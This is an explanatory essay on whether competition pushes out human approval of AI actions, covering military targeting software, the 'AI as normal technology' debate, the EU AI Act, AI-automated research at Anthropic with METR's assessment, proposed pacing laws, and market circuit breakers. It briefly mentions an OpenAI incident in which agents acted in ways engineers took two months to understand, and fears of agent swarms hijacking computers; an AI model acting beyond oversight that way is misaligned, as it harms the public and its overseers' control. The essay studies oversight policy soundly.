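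A US Army operator told Katrina Manson of *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with the military's Maven software, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Emelia Probasco found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

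A person still approved each target in both countries, but the approval took so little time that it barely limited the pace. Competition does not seem to have caused this in Gaza, since Israel's opponent had no comparable system. Abraham's interviewees described commanders demanding more targets. An organisation can reduce the time people spend on approval simply because it wants more output.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, warns in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which two sides' machines react to each other so quickly that a minor clash escalates before any commander can stop it. Enemies have no equivalent of the regulator who can halt a stock market. Each government might prefer to keep people in charge but remove the human step anyway, for fear that the other side already has. At the time, at least 30 countries already had defensive weapons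 that could fire at incoming missiles and rockets by themselves under human supervision, because a crew may have only seconds to react.

Speed matters less when a decision can wait. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gains much by launching a few minutes sooner, and a mistaken nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for both.

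### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings, jobs and training around them. New AI products can reach everyone at once, but people still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

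They also expect firms to supervise AI out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Races to cut corners on safety have been common, as in meatpacking, mining and early aviation, because firms could leave other people to bear the costs. The races ended when regulators made firms bear those costs themselves, so that cutting corners was no longer profitable.

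Their modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases are good evidence that competition can reward safety, but weaker evidence that it keeps the human step, because Waymo succeeded by removing the driver after long testing.

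Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that competition tends to remove human approval of each action. They write that if a person must approve every action, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They favour audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic stops instead. They disagree with Branwen about whether anything else would limit the pace, and they think the slowness of organisations will. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

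### Does 2026 fit their account?

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what would count as evidence against their thesis. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish deployment (making a product available) from diffusion (people changing how they work). Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

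The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about AI development running out of control, expects competition to push the human step out. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may be gradual at first, but points out that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to whether progress happens in a laboratory largely cut off from the world or through repeated use outside it. Organisations can slow progress only if it depends on that outside use.

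The two camps found more agreement than they expected in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that *Asterisk* published in November 2025. Both expected industries to hand over tasks slowly until AI could do virtually everything people can, and they wrote that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before then. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

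Outside software, the adoption figures support them better. The head of Nasscom, India's technology industry association, told Business Today in September that companies there would need five to ten years to put existing AI to use even if all innovation stopped (*India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway*, 2026). In Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo sees no gain yet for American companies outside technology. Narayanan maintained in a July speech to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct unless something like self-improving AI breaks with the past.

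Slow adoption does not show that firms will keep the human step, because firms that haven't adopted AI agents have no such step to drop. The better test is what firms do once they use agents heavily, and that evidence favours Branwen. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, and Anthropic stopped requiring human review for one set of files after another. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software companies, reports that Meta and Uber consider engineers' use of AI in performance reviews.

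Amazon, by contrast, began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes in its retail business after a rise in outages, according to the same newsletter. The newsletter blames AI agents for the outages, but Amazon has denied that AI-written code caused them. Whatever the cause, outages that hurt the firm itself led it to restore a human step, as the game predicts.

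Some of the pressure may also be exaggerated. *The safeguard that's eating itself*, a practitioner's piece for the UK technology trade association techUK, notes that the loudest warnings to adopt agents or die come from people selling the models. But managers act on the profit they think is at stake, so an exaggerated threat can lead them to remove the human step just as a real one can.

### Liability, licences and insurance

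Legal and professional rules discourage removing the human step. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. Doctors who use AI to transcribe their notes still treat their patients themselves. Lawyers have to sign what they file in court, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented.

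Insurance can encourage firms to drop the human step or to keep it. It usually spreads the cost of accidents, which makes dropping the step cheaper unless the insurer charges more for unsupervised AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. A firm without cover pays for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful. But if the exclusion applies to any use of AI, keeping people in charge doesn't get a firm any more cover.

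Some laws require a person to make each decision. Since January 2025, for example, health insurers in California have been able to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician makes the decision. Such a law keeps a person in the process, but that person may still work very quickly. In 2023, *ProPublica* reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off refusals flagged by a computer, rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests.

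### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most ambitious legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and running safety components of transport systems, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

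That duty only requires making human intervention possible, so an AI system could process a thousand loan applications a minute and still comply. The only use with a stricter rule is remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features, where nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

| Rule | What people must do | Does each action wait for a person? |
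|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk uses | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, remote identification | Two people confirm each match, with exceptions | Yes |
| California, refusals of medical care | A licensed clinician decides each one | Yes, but with no minimum time |
| US court filings | A lawyer signs each one | Yes, but with no minimum time |

Article 14 also does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the National Law Review describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December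 2027* that the Article 14 duty itself is unchanged.

Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt until their makers significantly redesign them, according to Modulos, which sells software for complying with such rules. Public authorities, however, must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. Firms therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, thinks the amendment changed little except the timetable, as she writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Its supporters presented the amendment as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, so competition has already delayed the legal duty that was meant to withstand it.

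### When the step survives

Competition is least likely to push out human approval where approval takes up little of the total time. If a drug trial lasts a year and approval takes a day, dropping the approval saves about 0.3% of the time, which is too little to give a rival a winning advantage. If an agent writes a software change in an hour and then waits a day for a reviewer, dropping the review makes the change 25 times faster.

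The firm must also bear the consequences of its accidents, and soon enough to affect the managers who removed the human step. Self-driving car companies meet this condition, since crashes are public and regulators can withdraw a licence within days. But a lender whose AI wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty may never find out, because those applicants don't know the rejection was a mistake.

Where neither condition holds, every serious rival has to be under the same obligation, and outsiders have to be able to check that they meet it. Proposed agreements among AI developers to slow down together face the same difficulty. A signature shows a regulator that a clinician signed a refusal, but not how long the decision took. A limit on how many refusals one clinician may sign per hour would preserve the delay, and inspectors could enforce it using the insurer's records.

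Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their case on misuse relies on strengthening society's defences instead. Defenders who wait for human approval before blocking an automated attack give the attacker more time.

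## Do people still set the pace of AI research, and could a rule keep it so?

AI laboratories may have the strongest reason of any firm to remove the human step, because the models they sell also help to build the next models. Correcting electricity bills faster does not improve the agent that corrects them, but faster AI research leads sooner to a new agent that does the research even faster.

Suppose a laboratory needs six months to build a model: three for decisions that people make and three for work that AI does. If each new model does the AI's share twice as fast as the last, the next models take 4.5, 3.75 and about 3.4 months, and none takes less than three. Now suppose AI makes the decisions too, and the time for the whole job halves with each model. The next models take three months, six weeks and three weeks. Eventually the supply of computing power would set the pace, as Anthropic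 expects, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

People learn how a model misbehaves by testing and using it, which takes time. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand what their agents had been doing in the incident of May to July 2026. If a new model had come out every three weeks, they would have been nearly three models behind by then.

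Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about how far it will go. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a workshop held in July 2025. Some experts there thought automated research could speed up AI dramatically and produce extremely dangerous systems, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

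### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to judge who had led the work, and employees still supervised the part that Claude led.

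A company's models may misjudge their own contribution. Sorting work by who led it can also make a gradual change look sudden. If Claude's part in a typical project grew from 45% to 55%, a rule that credited whoever did more than half would switch credit for almost every project to Claude. The rise is probably real, but the method may make it look steeper than it was.

People might still set the pace by deciding which experiments to run, since a laboratory can't test every idea. But a laboratory has good reason to leave that choice to people only while they choose better than the models do. If a model chose better, having a person pick each experiment would slow research and waste computing power.

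### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the closest outside look at the effect on speed, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

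METR tracked an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

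Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess were exact, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

AI is probably also speeding up work that people lead. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. That comparison is rough, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, but it suggests that human supervision no longer keeps research at its former speed. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

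Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the size of the speed-up.

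*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public can miss. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

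A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rule that took effect at such a threshold would be weak if only the company could see the numbers.

### What Amodei wants to limit

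In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. He worried that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the OpenAI incident could recur with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. This is premise 6, that people use the time gained to find and fix harm.

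Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He ruled out a halt to training.

At the end of November he turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model, began using it internally, or released it. Government or licensed outside testers could block a release or internal training. A company whose model crossed a capability threshold could not continue unless its safety measures had improved to match.

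Under the speed limit, a company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei distinguishes the limit from banning AI in research, since companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding.

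To enforce the wait, an inspector has to know when a model is "significantly" more capable and which work improves future models. Capability is probably easier to judge, because standard tests exist. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Research is harder to classify, because an engineer who makes training more stable may make the next model both safer and more capable. The embedded evaluators would be well placed to check, since they could see what staff were using a new model for.

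Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can still use it. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

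### How much would a waiting period slow research?

A waiting period slows AI research even if nobody reads or approves anything, because a company can't use a new model for capability research until the period ends. With a 14-day wait, a company can use a new model to build its successor at most 26 times a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the limit is four to six times.

How much this delays research depends on how much the new model would speed it up. Amodei's limit covers the new model, so the company can presumably keep using the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would have done in about 11.7, so the company loses about 2.3 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company loses about 12.6 days.

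| Length of wait | Days lost if the new model is 20% faster | Days lost if it is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 | 12.6 |
| 60 days | 10 | 54 |
| 90 days | 15 | 81 |

So the rule has little effect while models improve gradually and a larger one when a new model is far more capable than earlier ones, which is also when people most need time to study it.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He imagines Anthropic losing control after six more generations of Claude. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the assumptions in the table's middle column, it would gain about two weeks. He wants companies to stop instead, without waiting for their rivals.

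Amodei answers that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Two weeks is enough to run tests, but understanding the OpenAI agents' behaviour took two months. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have been long enough for that.

### Who should set the pace?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, as in the game between rival firms but on a larger scale.

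Four of Amodei's competitors supported the first essay within hours, according to Parekh: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. Endorsing an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, so it is weaker evidence of support than a matching delay would be.

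In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to the industry regulating itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the embedded evaluators, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators without that backing would depend on the company they inspect, and many might apply for its far better-paid jobs. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

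METR's assessment partly answers Karpf, since its staff took no money from Anthropic and published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's own. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, which is the kind of dependence he describes. A law could give evaluators access that the company cannot withdraw and let a regulator read the unredacted version.

A limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. By his estimate, US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If research stopped completely during each wait, six generations with waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months longer and use up the whole lead. If research continued with the old models and each new one made it only 20% faster, the same six waits would add two to three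 months. The rule would therefore use up most of the lead when the leaps between models are large, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is most necessary.

He proposes to protect the lead with tighter chip export controls while seeking agreements with China. Any such agreement would need a way to verify that a laboratory was not using its newest model in research, which is hard even at Anthropic, where inspectors are invited in.

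### What is binding so far

No law described in these proposals yet limits how fast a company may use AI to improve AI. Several US states require developers to publish their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic supports these requirements but considers them insufficient. At the White House on 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, a team to check them, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

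| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit the pace of research? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on publishing safety practices | Law | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, six companies | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | No, but they can measure it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Yes, slightly |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Voluntary, until at least January | Yes, for one model |
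| Wait of 60 to 90 days, set by law | Proposal | Yes |

Anthropic can therefore end every limit on pace in the table at any time. It listed on the stock exchange in November, so it also has shareholders to answer to.

### A limit on research or a limit on use

Slowing the use of AI doesn't necessarily slow AI research, or vice versa. If the electricity supplier's operators approve every bill correction by hand, customers are safer from a faulty agent, but the laboratory that built the agent works on its successor at the same speed. If every laboratory stopped improving its models tomorrow, firms could still spend years putting the existing ones to work.

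Many uses of AI will stay slow without any rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives examples from Anthropic's account of self-improving AI: learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, and an election can't be held before the constitution allows. These delays protect people from some effects of a more capable model, but they don't slow the research that produces it, which a few companies do mostly on computers.

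A rule requiring human approval works better for the use of AI than for AI research. A payment or a prescription takes effect at an identifiable moment, and a bank or pharmacy can refuse to proceed until someone signs. If people in a laboratory had to approve each experiment, they would lose most of the speed that AI brings, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had stopped checking. A regulator could more easily require approval for a few large decisions, such as starting a training run or letting a new model do research. But each of those decisions authorises an enormous number of later actions, and an executive can sign in a minute. To slow research reliably, the rule has to set the length of the wait as well as who signs at the end of it.

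## Do circuit breakers, speed bumps and staged rollouts work as speed limits?

A waiting period slows a laboratory no matter how quickly someone signs off at the end. Stock exchanges and software companies have used similar limits for decades, and computers enforce most of them. Examples include circuit breakers, staged rollouts and speed bumps (fixed delays added to every action of a given kind). The best records of how such limits perform under stress come from markets.

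### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

That afternoon a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report on what followed, written by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures.

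The seller's program already had a rate limit. It aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. On a calm day this stops a big seller from swamping the buyers. But high-frequency firms were buying contracts and selling them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and so let the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, according to the official report, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same fund company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

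Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that usually stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a tenth of what the fund company was selling. Buyers had nearly run out by 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time, when less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This pause is triggered when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through until the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. the contract was nearly back to its level before the drop.

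The official report concluded that a pause gives traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset, according to a passage reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, also credited the five-second pause with bringing buyers back. Few people can rethink a trading strategy in that time, so most of the reassessment was probably automated. Buyers might have returned anyway because prices were so low, but the timing makes the pause a plausible cause.

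The pause in futures trading covered one contract, and many individual shares kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The US stock exchange IEX wrote in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) that the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better.

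### The market-wide halts of March 2020

Since 2012 the US rules have been based on falls in the S&P 500, with lower thresholds than before. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. As the pandemic spread, the 7% halt was triggered four times in eight trading days, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms.

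| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market fell further after every halt, but each halt could give people 15 minutes to work out what shares were worth. The working group found that volatility fell soon after each reopening to the level of other days that spring. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A study by the WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. In both cases, exchanges were assessing their own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened on 16 March without a halt.

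Parts of this automatic system still depended on people. The futures exchange did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand when they heard that the threshold had been crossed. That took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

### A thousand halts in one morning

After 2010 the exchanges also gave each share its own circuit breaker. If a share's best price on offer stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average price, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large shares, and in 2015 it was twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

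These breakers faced their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened after a sell-off in Asia. They tripped 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of those halts, 1,058 were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like a single share but hold many, and similar products. Nearly half the shares these funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange when the funds opened, so traders had to guess what a fund was worth. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) traced the pauses to a surge of orders that came as the firms that usually fill them withdrew.

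A halt helps only if the market is in better order when it ends, and on August 24, 2015, it often wasn't. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that 90 of the 462 funds it covered were halted, 50 of them more than four times and one 11 times. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the exchanges had uniform rules for stopping trading but not for restarting it, and that some halts came within a minute of a reopening. Most of the halts also delayed the recovery, since 60% came while prices were climbing back from their lows (Nadig, *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, 2015).

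Exchanges later worked on how trading restarts after a halt. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed matching the halt procedures for shares, funds and futures. Some exchanges also began to extend a halt automatically when buy and sell orders were still too far apart. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with such an extension in March 2020 were less likely to trigger another halt soon after reopening.

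### China's four days and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. After trading resumed, losses took seven minutes to reach 7% (Bloomberg, *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, 2016). On Thursday the breaker closed the market less than half an hour after the open. The regulator suspended it from the next day, saying its negative effect had outweighed its positive one (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). The regulator thought the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (2016).

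Economists call the suspected mechanism the magnet effect. Suppose a shareholder wants to sell this week but is in no hurry. If the market is down 5% and trading will stop for the day when the fall reaches 7%, waiting an hour may mean not selling today, so the shareholder sells now. Others reason the same way, and their selling pushes the market down to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which a coming halt makes prices more volatile and the halt itself more likely.

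American data give little support at the 7% threshold to the magnet theory, which predicts that traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then turned back. On the four days with halts, it kept falling afterwards but never reached the next threshold of 13%, stopping at scattered levels between 8% and 12.2%. The WFE study found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Research on the four days when China's circuit breaker was in force has produced conflicting results.

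The design of the thresholds may explain much of the difference. In China, the threshold for closing the market was only two percentage points beyond the one for a short pause, while in the United States the gap is 13 points. The United States had made the same mistake earlier. On 27 October 1997, a 4.5% fall stopped trading for half an hour. After the reopening, the market took 24 minutes to drop to the second threshold, about 7%, and closed for the day. The exchanges concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of closure may have added to the selling. They raised the thresholds in 1998, and lowered them after the breaker did not trip in the 2010 Flash Crash. Circuit breakers have gone through thirty years of adjustment even though they depend on one number that is easy to measure every second, and few AI systems produce a number like that.

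A daily cap on AI agents' actions could set off a rush to act before the cap is reached, much as the catch limit did in the halibut fleet.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

The stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, partly by sending it through 38 miles of coiled fibre. The delay is meant to protect the many investors who leave orders on IEX that follow the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges. When that midpoint moves, a very fast trader may see the change before IEX does and try to buy from an investor at the old price. IEX updates the waiting orders without the delay, so the old price is gone by the time the fast trader's order arrives.

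When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, critics feared that its delay would make prices less reliable everywhere. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found that trading across the market instead got better by the usual measures. The results were worse in Canada, where the TSX Alpha exchange added a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second in 2015 but let some traders who post prices avoid it. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that those traders gained while costs rose on other exchanges. Who is exempt from a delay seems to matter at least as much as its length.

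The fastest trading firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain disrupts the signal. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov used this as a cleaner test and found that trading costs fell when rain took away these firms' speed advantage.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and fills them together at a single price. An order that arrives a microsecond earlier gains nothing, so traders have to compete on price. In support, the three showed that chances to profit from a gap between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, yet the profit on each hardly changed. Firms were spending heavily to capture the same profits sooner. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later used London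 data to estimate that ending these races to trade first would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Large stock exchanges have not adopted the proposal, and Taiwan's moved from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020.

Speed bumps and frequent auctions don't slow a market enough for a person to notice. A blink lasts several hundred times as long as IEX's delay, and a market with ten auctions a second can still collapse in a minute. Short speed bumps do remove the reward for being fastest, which reduces one pressure to automate. A delay meant to let people notice harm would have to last minutes or days, like the waiting periods proposed for AI research.

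### How a staged rollout works

A company that releases software in stages has to settle four things beforehand:

1. The first group. It might be the company's own staff and then 1% of customers, with a mixture of machines like the rest.
2. The waiting time before the release widens.
3. The health measure, such as crashes per thousand machines, with a level that counts as bad.
4. The reversal. If the measure reaches that level, the release stops and the old version returns without anyone having to decide.

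Suppose a company has 10 million machines and releases an update to 1%, 10%, 50% and finally 100% of them. The table shows how many machines a fault reaches, depending on how long the company takes to notice it and stop the release.

| Time to notice and stop | All at once | Stages one hour apart | Stages one day apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 90 minutes | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
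| 2½ hours | 10 million | 5 million | 100,000 |
| 4 hours | 10 million | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 30 hours | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |

A staged rollout protects customers when each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice a fault. Hourly stages give no protection against a fault that takes four hours to show. In July 2024, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file. If it had first sent the file to 1% of computers and waited two hours, the crashes would have been limited to about 85,000 computers, and repairs would have taken about 10,000 hours of work instead of the million estimated earlier.

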